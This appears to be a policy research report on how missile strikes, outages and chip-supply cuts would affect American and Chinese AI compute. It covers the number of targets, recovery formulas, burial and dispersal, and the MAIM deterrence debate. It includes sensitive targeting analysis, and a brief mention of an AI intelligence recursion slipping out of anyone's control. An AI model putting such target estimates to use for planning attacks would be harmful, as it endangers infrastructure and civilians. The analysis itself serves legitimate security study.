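The grid could also suffer, because destroying a region's data centers would instantly remove their demand, much as the switch to backup power did. PJM lost just under 4% of its total demand in July 2026 and rebalanced the grid within nine minutes, without serious problems. NERC warns that the risk increases as data centers grow. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for data centers by December 31, 2026, but PJM doesn't expect rules on how well they must tolerate voltage dips until 2027.

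### A missing address at Amazon

Services can also fail across a region even when every building is intact. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in its Northern Virginia cloud region that lasted about 14.5 hours on October 19 and 20, 2025. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address system. Amazon runs three copies of the software that updates these addresses, one in each of three availability zones, so that updates continue if a zone is lost. One copy was running unusually late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address. Having three copies didn't prevent this because they all changed the same record.

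Amazon restored the address in less than three hours. By then, the system that manages its physical servers had lost track of many of them, and re-registering them all overloaded it. Customers had trouble starting new servers for another eleven hours, but servers already running stayed healthy. The same thing happened in the Emirates after the drone strikes of March 2026.

Some effects spread beyond Virginia. Some customers couldn't sign in to Amazon's management console in other cloud regions, and a data-analysis service rejected some logins worldwide because it checked them in Virginia. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables elsewhere could still use them, although updates reached the copies late.

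The harm from losing a building therefore depends heavily on which shared systems it runs. A strike could destroy several halls of AI chips with little effect on ordinary services, while a smaller strike on a control system could affect customers on other continents. The October outage is a poor guide to how long disruption from a strike would last, because Amazon had to repair only software.

### Saving and restarting a training run

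Developers protect a training run by regularly saving a checkpoint, which contains the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the training algorithm's running totals, and a record of which data the run has already used. After a failure, the developer loads the latest checkpoint onto working chips and repeats only the work done since. With hourly checkpoints, the developer loses half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart.

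Checkpoints are small enough to store far away. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes Llama 4 Behemoth, with 2 trillion parameters, as the largest model whose training details were known. A checkpoint commonly takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 28 terabytes for a model of that size. Tom's Hardware reported that a Chinese research network moved 72 terabytes over 1,000 km in a test. A developer that frequently copied checkpoints to another region could lose an entire region and still have a model that was only hours out of date.

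The chips are much harder to replace. If a developer loses a fraction *f* of the chips in a run, the remaining work takes 1/(1 − *f*) times as long. A 100-day run that lost half its chips at the midpoint would need another 100 days instead of 50, even if the restart went perfectly.

Ordinary training can also stop when most of its chips are fine. The chips work in lockstep, so one that fails or slows down holds up the rest. In a large cluster this happens constantly:

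time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, and a cluster of 1.2 million has one every 26 seconds.

Google researchers have developed a training method that copes with this much better (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). It divides the chips into groups that each train their own copy of the model. The groups regularly send pieces of their copies to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and sends the result back. If a group fails, the others carry on without it, and when it returns, it copies the current model from one of them.

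In a simulation of failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work when it was divided into eight groups. With conventional training, it spent 58% if training could shrink to the surviving chips and 27% if it couldn't. The resulting models did about equally well on language and vision tests.

If each of the eight groups were in a different region, losing one region would slow training by about an eighth without stopping it. But in the simulations, chips failed at random and later came back, whereas a strike could permanently remove a whole group. A strike could also destroy the central program, so it would need a backup in another region. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) has since described training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with fairly ordinary network links.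 Behemoth is more than 160 times that size, so the method still needs a public test on the largest models.

### Can one run span distant sites?

Public tests show that two distant sites can train one model with little loss of speed. Usually, each site gets a full copy of the model and a different share of the data, and calculates how its share would change the model's parameters. The sites then exchange these changes, average them and apply the result to every copy. Chips within a site combine their changes first, so less data crosses the link between sites.

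NVIDIA tested this with a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, half near Chicago and half in Northern Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. The table compares NVIDIA's result with other published ones.

| Test | Distance | Chips | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | About 1,000 km | 3,072 | Over 96% |
| China Telecom | 120 km | 1,024 | Over 95% |
| Future Network Test Facility, China | Not given | Not given | 98% |
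| Epoch AI (calculation only) | 4,800 km of cable | 3.7 million | At least 95% |

Microsoft is building for this on a much larger scale. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single site. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that the company's two Fairwater campuses are directly connected, and GeekWire puts them roughly 1,100 km apart. Microsoft hasn't published how fast a training run goes when it is split between them.

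Meta's experience suggests that the largest runs are harder to split than NVIDIA's test implies. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that since Llama 4, Meta has trained models on more than 100,000 chips spread across several buildings that are relatively close together. Meta expects future runs to need sites more than 200 km apart, where the links may carry an eighth or less of the data that the chips could send. The best way to divide the work also depends on the model, since splitting the data between buildings suits some designs, while others run faster if each building handles different layers.

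Epoch AI analyzed a much larger network, in which a 10 GW run would train a 72-trillion-parameter model across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each training step would take about 4.8 seconds. Sending a 16-bit update for every parameter would take 0.19 seconds over a link of 6 million gigabits per second, and the signal's travel time would add 0.02 seconds. Even if computation paused during each exchange, the run would be less than 5% slower. The link would need about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch estimates the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

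#### China's long-distance networks

Chinese headlines are more impressive than the published tests behind them. Gizmodo (2025) describes the Future Network Test Facility as a 55,000 km optical network that lets computing centers in 40 cities work as a unified system. The 98% in the table comes from the facility's project director, Liu Yunjie. That figure is hard to compare with NVIDIA's result without the model size, number of chips or distance. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) calls the facility a test environment for future networks, which makes it sound less like a national supercomputer in daily use.

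China Telecom's trials are more informative. MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* gives the 120 km result in the table. Developing Telecoms reports another trial, in which the company trained a 177-billion-parameter model over 500 km, farther than Ulanqab is from Beijing, and could recover from faults within minutes. Chinese researchers have also split training among three data centers using Huawei's chips, but the test in *GeoPipe* (2025) used only 64 chips.

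#### Does splitting a run protect it?

Splitting a training run across sites makes it easier to interrupt unless the surviving sites can continue without the others. If each of Epoch's 23 sites were independently out of action 1% of the time, at least one would be out 21% of the time, and a run that kept all 23 in strict lockstep would stop whenever any site was out. An attack on one region could also take out both halves of a run split between Hohhot and Ulanqab, which are close together, but probably not both halves of one split between Wisconsin and Georgia.

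Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than some other kinds of training. The model attempts many problems and learns from its scores, so one site can generate the attempts while another updates the model. *TensorHub* (2026) tested this in two data centers with 24 chips. Better handling of transfers between the data centers cut the time for each training step from 68 seconds to 60. If the site generating attempts went down, the developer could move that work to other suitable chips without losing the model.

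### How quickly would new chips make up the loss?

The national setback depends mainly on how fast compute is growing. Suppose that installed compute doubles every *T* months and an attack destroys a fraction *f* of it. If companies keep adding chips on their original schedule, compute after *t* months, as a multiple of the level before the attack, is:

2^(t/T) − f

It's back to the earlier level when this equals 1, which happens after:

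recovery time = T × log₂(1 + f)

Even then, the country has less compute than it would have had without the attack. The delay, measured in months behind the original schedule, shrinks as new chips make the lost ones a smaller share of the total. The table assumes that compute doubles every 12 months.

| Compute lost | Recovery time | Delay after one year | Delay after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
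| 20% | 3.2 months | 1.8 months | 0.9 months |
| 50% | 7.0 months | 5.0 months | 2.3 months |
| 90% | 11.1 months | 10.3 months | 4.4 months |

By this formula, replacing all of Inner Mongolia's compute, about 13% of China's total, would take 2.1 months. Replacing Texas's would take 3.3 months at the state's 2024 share of American capacity and 5.1 months at its projected 2030 share.

A doubling time of 12 months fits China well. Its official figure for AI compute grew by 54% in the first seven months of 2026, a rate that doubles it in about 11 months. The doubling time is less certain for the United States, where Xie and colleagues project that the power capacity of AI data centers will double only about every three years. At that rate, the country would need more than 15 months to recover from losing Texas in 2030. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because their method misses some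 projects and newer chips do more work per megawatt.

The formula also assumes that an attack doesn't affect future construction. Texas accounts for 39% of the capacity that Xie and colleagues expect the United States to add between 2024 and 2030. If companies could no longer build there and didn't move those projects elsewhere, the country would take 5.1 months instead of 3.3 to recover from losing Texas's 2024 share. Recovery would also take longer if there were further attacks or if investors were reluctant to fund new data centers that might be attacked.

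A national average doesn't show how much individual companies would lose. A developer that trains its models on a single campus could lose almost all of its compute even if the country lost only 5%. Its recovery would depend on whether other companies would rent it chips.

### What if chips stop arriving?

Recovery takes far longer if an attack also cuts the supply of new chips. If the country receives only a fraction *s* of the chips it was expecting, the formula becomes:

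recovery time = T × log₂(1 + f/s)

| Compute lost | All chips arrive | Half arrive | A tenth arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 months | 5.8 months | 19 months |
| 50% | 7.0 months | 12 months | 31 months |
| 90% | 11.1 months | 18 months | 40 months |

If only a tenth of the expected chips arrive, recovering from a 20% loss takes longer than recovering from a 90% loss would with normal supply. The last column assumes the shortage never eases, so it overstates the recovery time if factories can be repaired within a year or two.

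A chip shortage also does more harm the longer it lasts. Suppose an attacker destroys no data centers but cuts the supply of chips by 90%. After one year the country is 10.3 months behind schedule, the same as if it had lost 90% of its existing compute and kept its supply. After two years it is 19.5 months behind, compared with 4.4 months if it had lost the compute instead.

Both countries depend on very few suppliers. The United States gets most of its advanced AI chips from TSMC's factories, mainly in Taiwan. China would struggle to quickly replace even one flagship campus such as Horinger, which probably has about a ninth of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

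### A simulation of larger attacks

A published simulation extends this reasoning to attacks that destroy most of a country's compute. It estimates how long the attacks would delay milestones such as AI that can outperform people at AI research, or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

The simulation starts with an estimate of the "effective compute" needed for each milestone. Effective compute combines the number of chips with the efficiency of the software, so a method that halves the calculations needed to train a model has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The simulation then uses a forecast of global chip production to estimate the total available, and divides it between countries and sites with the help of Epoch's data. It also estimates how fast software improves, which depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. The delay is how much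 later a country reaches the milestone after an attack than it would have without one.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers | 50–90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply | Chip production | Almost ten times the peak delay, but only for early attacks |
| Medium | Both | Similar peak delay, and later attacks still work |
| Maximal | Both, then 90% of new compute every month | Much longer delay |

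These results agree with the simpler formulas. A single attack on data centers matters less as new chips arrive, while an attack on production keeps adding to the delay. Attacks on production work best early because a country close to superintelligence already has most of the chips it needs.

In the simulation, extensive attacks cause a delay of roughly one to five years. In the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produces a delay of more than three years. A serious attack would involve several dozen data centers and chip factories, some of which would need more than one strike.

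A country could recover much of the loss by pooling its surviving compute. In the simulation, the leading developer gets 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of all new compute, and uses all of it for research instead of serving customers. This nearly offsets the loss from the medium attack. If the attacker hits only chip production, pooling can even leave the leading developer with more compute than it would have had otherwise.

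China would face the harder task because it would have to hit many more sites than the United States would, with forces much less able to operate far from home. Destroying the factories that supply American companies would also cut off many of the Nvidia chips that reach China.

### How well do the simulation's assumptions hold up?

#### China's share of compute

The simulation begins with China holding about 14% of the world's AI compute and lowers this to 9% by the time of the attack, because it assumes export controls will partly close off imports, smuggling and rented chips abroad. By ChinaTalk's estimates, 36% of the compute available to Chinese companies is in other countries. Removing that compute reduces a 14% share to 9%, so 9% is a reasonable figure for compute inside China even if export controls don't tighten.

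China's true share of the world's compute could be considerably higher, because ChinaTalk's 90% range for the Chinese total corresponds to a share of about 9 to 24%. Compute inside China was also doubling roughly every 11 months in 2026, so China's share would fall only if compute elsewhere grew faster.

An error in the estimate of China's share could change the projected date of a milestone as much as a very large attack would. If compute doubles every 12 months, a country with 14% of the world total is 7.6 months ahead of where it would be with 9%. That is slightly longer than it would take to recover from losing half its compute.

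#### The number of targets

Epoch's count of data centers supports the estimate of several dozen targets in the United States, at least for an attack on half of the country's compute. The 99 sites it covers hold about 46% of the world's AI compute, and the United States has about 75%. Even if all 99 were American, they would hold only 61% of American compute. An attacker would then have to hit between 19 and 75 of them to destroy half of the country's compute, depending on how unevenly compute is spread among the smaller sites.

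Destroying 90% of American compute looks much harder than it is in the simulation. On Epoch's central estimate of its list's coverage, hitting every listed site wouldn't be enough, and an attacker would also have to find many smaller ones. But the simulation assumes that compute will become more concentrated in giant campuses, which would reduce the number of targets. Epoch also estimates that its list covers anywhere from 30 to 79% of American compute, so it may already include most of it.

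#### Pooling

The benefit of pooling depends on how much compute the leading developer had before the attack. Suppose it had a quarter of the national total. If an attack destroyed half of the country's compute and the government gave the developer 90% of the rest, the developer would have 45% of the original total, nearly twice what it started with. The attacker would have to destroy more than 72% of the country's compute to leave the developer with less than it had before.

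A government would find this difficult in practice because the surviving chips would be of different types and in many places, and most sites lack the fast links that conventional training needs. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo would help. Douillard and colleagues trained one model on two generations of Google's chips, although mixing chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia would be harder. Power might be a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI expects that a national project could get enough electricity for a very large training run but would run short of chips first.

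Pooling would also move chips from answering customers' questions to research just when the attack had reduced the supply, so businesses and the public would lose AI services even in regions that weren't hit. The simulation doesn't include this loss.

#### Continued construction

The simulation assumes that the country keeps building at full speed. This is its most favorable assumption for the defender, because private investors and insurers might refuse to fund or insure data centers after an enemy had shown it could destroy them. A government could pay instead, but Epoch AI puts construction at about $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, excluding chips, and the government would also be paying for a war and repairs to the power grid.

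## Have war and attack shaped where data centers are built?

China moved much of its industry inland in the 1960s and 1970s because it feared war, but there is little evidence that such fears decided where China or the United States put their data centers. Power, land, taxes and permits explain most of the locations in both countries. The first clear cases of attacks changing data center plans came in 2026, in the United Arab Emirates and Russia.

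### The Third Front

In 1964 Chinese leaders feared war with both the United States, which was stepping up its war in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union, a former ally. Most of China's heavy industry was near the coast or in the northeast, close to Soviet territory. In response, Mao Zedong launched the Third Front, a secret campaign to build a second industrial base in the mountains of the interior.

The campaign lasted until about 1980. The state spent around 205 billion yuan on it, roughly two fifths of its construction investment over the period, and started about 1,100 large and medium-sized projects. It put aircraft factories in Guizhou and electronics and machinery plants in Gansu, and moved machine-tool and bearing works from the northeast to Ningxia.

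Third Front planners told builders to stay close to mountains, scatter their factories and hide them, in caves if necessary. This made production expensive, because workshops that should have been next to each other ended up in separate valleys. The economist Barry Naughton estimated in 1988 that China's industrial output was 10 to 15% lower than it would have been without the campaign. In the 1980s the government reviewed about 1,900 Third Front factories and institutes. It judged 48% successful, 45% workable but inefficient, and 7% failures. No attack came, so nobody knows how well the factories would have survived one.

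### Ten miles out of town

The United States tried a much milder approach. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American officials worried that a few bombs could destroy whole industries. In August 1951, President Harry Truman announced a dispersal policy that asked companies to build new factories about 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 km) from likely targets, but not to move existing ones or shift industry from one region to another. Companies that cooperated could get faster tax write-offs.

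It's hard to say how many factories this policy moved, because companies were already leaving city centers for cheap suburban land near highways and would have built many of the same plants anyway. Its cost is also unclear, because the government paid through the tax system. Hydrogen bombs, first tested in 1952, soon made a separation of 10 or 20 miles look far too small.

### Is East Data West Computing a new Third Front?

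East Data West Computing has hubs in Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, where China also built Third Front factories to protect its industry from attack. The program's official documents give other reasons for the hubs' locations.

In the government's 2021 plan for the hubs, planners chose locations by energy supply, industry, market demand and climate. A planning official quoted in Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West* called large-scale growth in the east unsustainable because land and energy were running short. Regional development was another aim. Four of the eight hubs are in "economically backward regions", according to Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022). Stokols's *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan* (2025) describes a joint effort by several agencies to build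 data centers and energy infrastructure together.

"Secure and reliable" is one of the 2021 plan's four principles, but the measures under it are encryption, privacy protection and monitoring for data leaks. The plan also proposes trials of how to use data in emergencies, with public health, natural disasters and market supervision as examples.

Later statements are similar. The South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* reports that a 2023 plan required the network's core technology to be reliable and secure. *« Données à l’Est, calcul à l’Ouest »* (Opalinski, 2026) quotes Xi Jinping's 2021 call for digital infrastructure that is "secure and controllable". Chinese officials generally use that phrase for technology that foreigners can't cut off or break into, which has little to do with missiles.

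Public silence about war is weak evidence on its own, since the Third Front was secret too. The program's design is better evidence, and it looks very unlike a plan to survive an attack:

- Three of the eight hubs are in the east, including those around Shanghai and Guangzhou.
- Planners limited Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia to one cluster each at first, which packs compute together. Third Front planners scattered their factories.
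- The fastest-growing hub, Inner Mongolia, was mostly outside the Third Front. The campaign's core area stopped at a mountain pass south of Hohhot and Ulanqab, because land farther north was too exposed to a Soviet invasion.
- Zhongwei, in Ningxia, is about twice as far from the sea as Hohhot, but it has attracted much less AI compute.

Recent wars also cannot have been the original reason for the program. Hanso traces it to a government planning paper from March 2020, and China launched it on February 17, 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

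#### What analysts and military commentators add

Some analysts nonetheless see a security purpose. MERICS considers regional development the main motive, with "the added benefit of better insulating China's domestic market from external shocks". Those shocks could include war, but MERICS could equally mean sanctions or trade disputes.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* goes much further. It describes a 2024 Chinese initiative for more than 300 data centers that combine commercial and military functions, and concludes that China treats computing as "national defense infrastructure". It gives no source for either claim. Even if both are true, they don't show that military concerns shaped where the data centers were built, because an army can use a data center whose location planners chose for cheap electricity. The same applies to Hanso's suggestion that the program's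 compute might support military operations.

Chinese military commentary since the Gulf attacks has focused on American weaknesses. An August 2026 commentary on China.com's military channel argues that commercial data centers become legitimate targets once the American military depends on them. It reports that Iran hit Amazon's data center in Bahrain again in July, and that American intelligence analysis in the region became 90% less efficient. Nobody has confirmed the efficiency claim, which looks like propaganda. Still, Chinese readers now see data centers described as missile targets, so safety could influence where future ones are built, even though it probably didn't influence the location of the hubs.

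The program's economics are in doubt. Zhang, Li and Wang, in *Decarbonizing data centers through regional bits migration*, find that moving computing west saves energy but brings no economic benefit once they count further costs. MERICS cites an official estimate that the clusters would cost about 400 billion yuan a year to build, while China's whole data-center industry had a turnover of 150 billion yuan in 2021. These doubts are weak evidence of a hidden motive, because governments often accept losses to develop poorer regions, as China had earlier done with railways and power lines. The extra distance from the coast is best described as a side effect, and the idea that it was a strategic retreat is conjecture.

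### Why American companies build where they do

American companies choose data center sites mainly for power, fiber, tax breaks and quick permits. The defense sector helped create the biggest cluster, in Northern Virginia, but it drew companies toward the Pentagon, whereas a planner worried about attack would have kept them away from it.

National security has influenced American data center policy mostly through concerns about electricity. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) describes President Trump's April 2026 finding that the strained power grid was a growing threat to national defense. Sofi is concerned that factories might lack power in a war. The PJM grid region, which includes Virginia, has 55% of the country's titanium capacity and half of its aluminum capacity. It also has 48.5 GW of planned data centers, equal to about 30% of its peak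 demand in summer 2025. An arms factory and a data center could therefore compete for electricity even without a military strike.

The US federal government would struggle to make companies build data centers in safer places. Federal regulators oversee wholesale power markets, but states control local networks and retail prices. Less than three months after Trump's finding, New York's governor stopped new hyperscale data centers for a year to protect residents from higher bills. China's government has more control because large projects there need national approval. It could use that power to disperse compute, but so far it has mainly tried to prevent overbuilding.

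Some American think tanks want physical risk to get more attention, but their recommendations have not yet visibly changed where companies build. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends spreading data centers across more regions so that no single disaster or attack can paralyze the country. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for federal physical-security standards and extra data centers for redundancy, which it says would require faster permitting and more power.

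### The Emirati redesign

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of an attack changing the plans for an AI campus. In 2025 its government announced a 5 GW, 26-square-kilometer campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report of September 11, describes a review of the plan that began soon after Iran started firing missiles and drones at its neighbors. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it would now probably become a network of data centers across the country.

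| Part of the project | Reported plan |
|---|---|
| First phase (Stargate UAE, 1 GW, $30 billion) | Continue at the original site, with added protection |
| Remaining 4 GW | Probably spread over several places |
| Some facilities | Possibly underground |
| The most sensitive data, such as the military's | Possibly inside mountains |
| Defenses | Interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete |

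The plan isn't final. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. Reuters couldn't establish how the changes would affect the cost or schedule.

Spreading out the campus would stop one attack from threatening all 5 GW and would move much of it away from an air base that hosts American troops. The data centers would still be within Iran's range, because the whole country is. Ras Al Khaimah, one of the mountainous emirates, is a little over 100 km from the Iranian mainland, about half Abu Dhabi's distance, so a data center there would have to rely on rock for protection.

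Electricity would also limit the choice of sites. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, notes that the full campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country now uses. Several smaller sites would each need a strong grid connection or their own power plants.

Russia has responded to attacks as well. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) reports that in October, after Ukraine's drone strikes, the ministry approved recommendations that include bunkers for the most important sites. Cawley's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026) lists camouflage as another measure. Camouflage can't do much to protect a large data center whose location is already public, and bunkers take time to build.

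### What would burying data centers buy?

Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, opened the first part of a data center in tunnels inside a hill in Gui'an, Guizhou, in 2018, four years before East Data West Computing began. According to Chinese reports, the tunnels cover more than 30,000 square meters and are designed to hold about 300,000 servers, mainly to back up Tencent's most important data. The reports promote the hill's protection as well as the cool air, so safety probably played some part in the decision to build there.

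The site is a better model for protecting data than for protecting AI compute. At 300 to 500 watts per server, a typical range for ordinary machines, 300,000 servers would draw 90 to 150 MW. Colossus 2, the largest American AI campus, has about ten times as much IT power. A buried campus of that size would need far more excavation. It would still have to bring in power and release large amounts of heat outdoors, so burial would protect the chips better than it would keep them running during a war.

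Cost may be only a limited obstacle to burying AI data centers, because chips account for much of their price. As a guess, burying Stargate UAE might double its construction cost, which is about $12 billion at Epoch AI's rate per gigawatt. That would raise the project's price by 40%, from $30 billion to $42 billion. A government that expects to be attacked might accept even that large an increase.

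Delay could matter more. Suppose that a campus's chips are useful for five years and tunneling makes it open one year late. The owner is certain to lose a year of use. An attack at a random time would destroy two and a half years of use on average, so burying the campus saves more than it loses only if:

chance of an attack that burial would stop > 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40%

If tunneling took only three extra months, the threshold would be 10%. An Emirati official might reasonably think the risk is higher than that, but that estimate would be very hard to defend for a campus in Ohio. The threshold would be higher still for an owner who could quickly replace destroyed chips. Burying a site that holds copies of models and essential records makes more sense, because it needs little space and its contents may be irreplaceable.

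### What would spreading compute over more regions buy?

Spreading out data centers would help most where one region has a large share of a country's compute. Texas could have 34% of American AI capacity in 2030. If companies put half of its projected 12.1 GW in other states instead, the country would lose 17% of its compute if it lost Texas. Assuming that compute doubles every year and construction continues, recovery would take 2.7 months instead of 5.1. Halving Inner Mongolia's 13% share of Chinese compute would shorten recovery by only about one month, from 2.1 months to 1.1.

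If moving the 6 GW out of Texas meant waiting a year longer for power, the delay would cost around $33 billion at Phillips-Robins and colleagues' rate of $550 million per 100 MW. The wait could be longer, because new sites need their own grid connections and the Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that large transformers now take more than two years to arrive.

Latency is a much smaller problem. China's 2021 plan allows a one-way delay of 20 milliseconds between a cluster and its users. Data can travel up to 4,000 km through fiber in that time, so the limit rules out few places in the country. Training runs can also span distant sites if the links between them are fast enough.

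The strongest objection may be that more sites are harder to defend. In a simple example, the defender has 5 GW of compute and the attacker has ten missiles, each able to disable one site. The defender has either no air defenses or five batteries that each protect one site and stop 80% of the missiles aimed at it. The attacker knows which sites have batteries. The table gives the average loss.

| | Five sites of 1 GW | 25 sites of 200 MW |
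|---|---|---|
| No air defenses | 5 GW | 2 GW |
| Five batteries | 1.8 GW | 2 GW |

Spreading the compute cuts the loss by more than half when there are no defenses, but slightly increases it when there are five defensive batteries, because the attacker aims at ten of the 20 unprotected sites. The example overstates the likely losses at large campuses, since one missile would rarely disable a whole gigawatt. It also overstates them at small sites, which an attacker may not be able to find.

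Whether it is better to concentrate compute or spread it out therefore depends on the threat. The Emirates have air defenses but face large numbers of missiles and drones from a nearby enemy, so spreading compute across many sites could leave each site with less protection. American campuses have little dedicated protection against missiles but are far from any likely launcher. Spreading them out would help more against sabotage, storms and grid failures than against an attack from China.

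Ukraine protected government data from Russian missiles in 2022 by moving it to cloud servers abroad. Atlantic Council (2026) warns that this left Ukraine dependent on network links that Russia could disrupt. The United States and China are large enough to keep distant backups within their own borders, but data centers in different regions still need working links between them.

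## Does exposure deter a race for advanced AI or invite a strike?

Burying or spreading out data centers would make them harder to attack, but some strategists think rival countries are safer if each can disrupt the other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a country that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The current locations of data centers don't fit this idea well, because American conventional weapons can reach Chinese data centers, but Chinese conventional weapons can't reach the largest American ones.

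### How MAIM would work

MAIM starts from the fear that superintelligence would let one country build weapons that overwhelm all others, perhaps even their nuclear forces. Rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use it. But they could stop its development, because AI projects depend on enormous data centers, a fragile supply of chips and companies with weak security. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone recommends it. They want to make sabotage predictable enough that countries hold back from such projects.

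They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. It could also end with nobody in control of the AI, so even the leading country's allies might want to stop it.

MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction in that a country acts first to stop a rival's AI project, rather than retaliating after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program.

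The sabotage would start quietly and get worse if the rival carried on:

| Step | Example | Does the target's location matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Stealing details of a project | Little |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoiling a training run | Little |
| Open cyberattack | Visibly disrupting a data center | Little |
| Physical attack | Missiles fired at a data center | A great deal |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | It varies |

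Large data centers make a project visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the biggest ones produce too much heat to bury easily. Hendrycks and colleagues say that even a secret government program in a desert compound would be visible to rivals. They recommend keeping data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians, and reaching understandings not to harden them.

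American companies already plan to put 67% of new facilities in rural areas, according to the Modern War Institute article. But remote sites could make an attack more tempting. Karl Mueller of RAND, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), notes that governments sometimes put likely targets near civilians to make the threat of retaliation more believable. A strike on an isolated campus in Texas would cause less outrage than one in the suburbs of Washington, so an attacker might expect a milder response.

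### Is a delay worth the risk of nuclear war?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would carry out a MAIM threat. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data center would be a greater provocation. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

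Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is about right for China's ability to strike the United States. It seems too strong for the United States' ability to strike China, since China has reported only 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips and the United States has thousands of long-range missiles. The United States would still need several missiles for a large campus, and Chinese defenses would stop some of them.

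A simple rule shows what a leader would have to believe. Ignoring other costs, a strike makes sense only if:

added risk of nuclear war < cut in the risk of domination × (harm of domination ÷ harm of nuclear war)

Suppose a leader thinks domination would be half as bad as nuclear war, and that the delay from a strike would cut the chance of domination by 10 percentage points. The leader should accept at most a 5% risk of nuclear war, and the risk from open strikes on dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country could easily exceed that. If the leader instead thinks domination would be as bad as nuclear war, and that a strike would cut its chance by 50 points, they should accept a risk of up to 50%. The decision therefore depends heavily on leaders' beliefs about superintelligence, the part of the calculation for which they have the least evidence.

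Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race itself. States that fear domination will consider attacking with or without MAIM, and an agreed escalation ladder gives them milder options to try first. This is a good defense of the milder options but a weaker one of missile strikes, because a government that has publicly threatened a strike may feel it has to follow through. Mazarr also objects that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first.

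### Would a rival see the danger in time?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that no single step may seem worth a war. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand such steps, at different times in different fields. In an earlier critique, he and two RAND colleagues warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a sudden advance could catch a rival off guard.

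Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the red line. They think recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The critic David Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines can be somewhat vague. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has taken the grid down.

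That comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a recursion could be almost invisible from outside. If a company moved its chips from answering customers to automated research, the campus would look the same from above and might draw about as much power as before. A rival can therefore use satellites to find the campus but not to decide when to strike it.

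A government would need spies or inspectors to know when to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest inspecting data centers, and expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept inspections. MIRI, an AI safety research group, argues in *Refining MAIM* that this kind of deterrence needs a level of progress that outsiders can detect in time to interrupt the work and prevent smarter-than-human AI. Nobody has shown that such a level exists.

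### What would a delay achieve?

Destroying compute would delay a country's AI program, perhaps by one to five years in the simulation of large attacks, but a determined country could rebuild and continue. Mazarr and his colleagues also argued that the threat gives a country little reason to stop. In their view, halting the program would hurt the country about as much as losing the program to sabotage, so it might as well race and hope to finish first.

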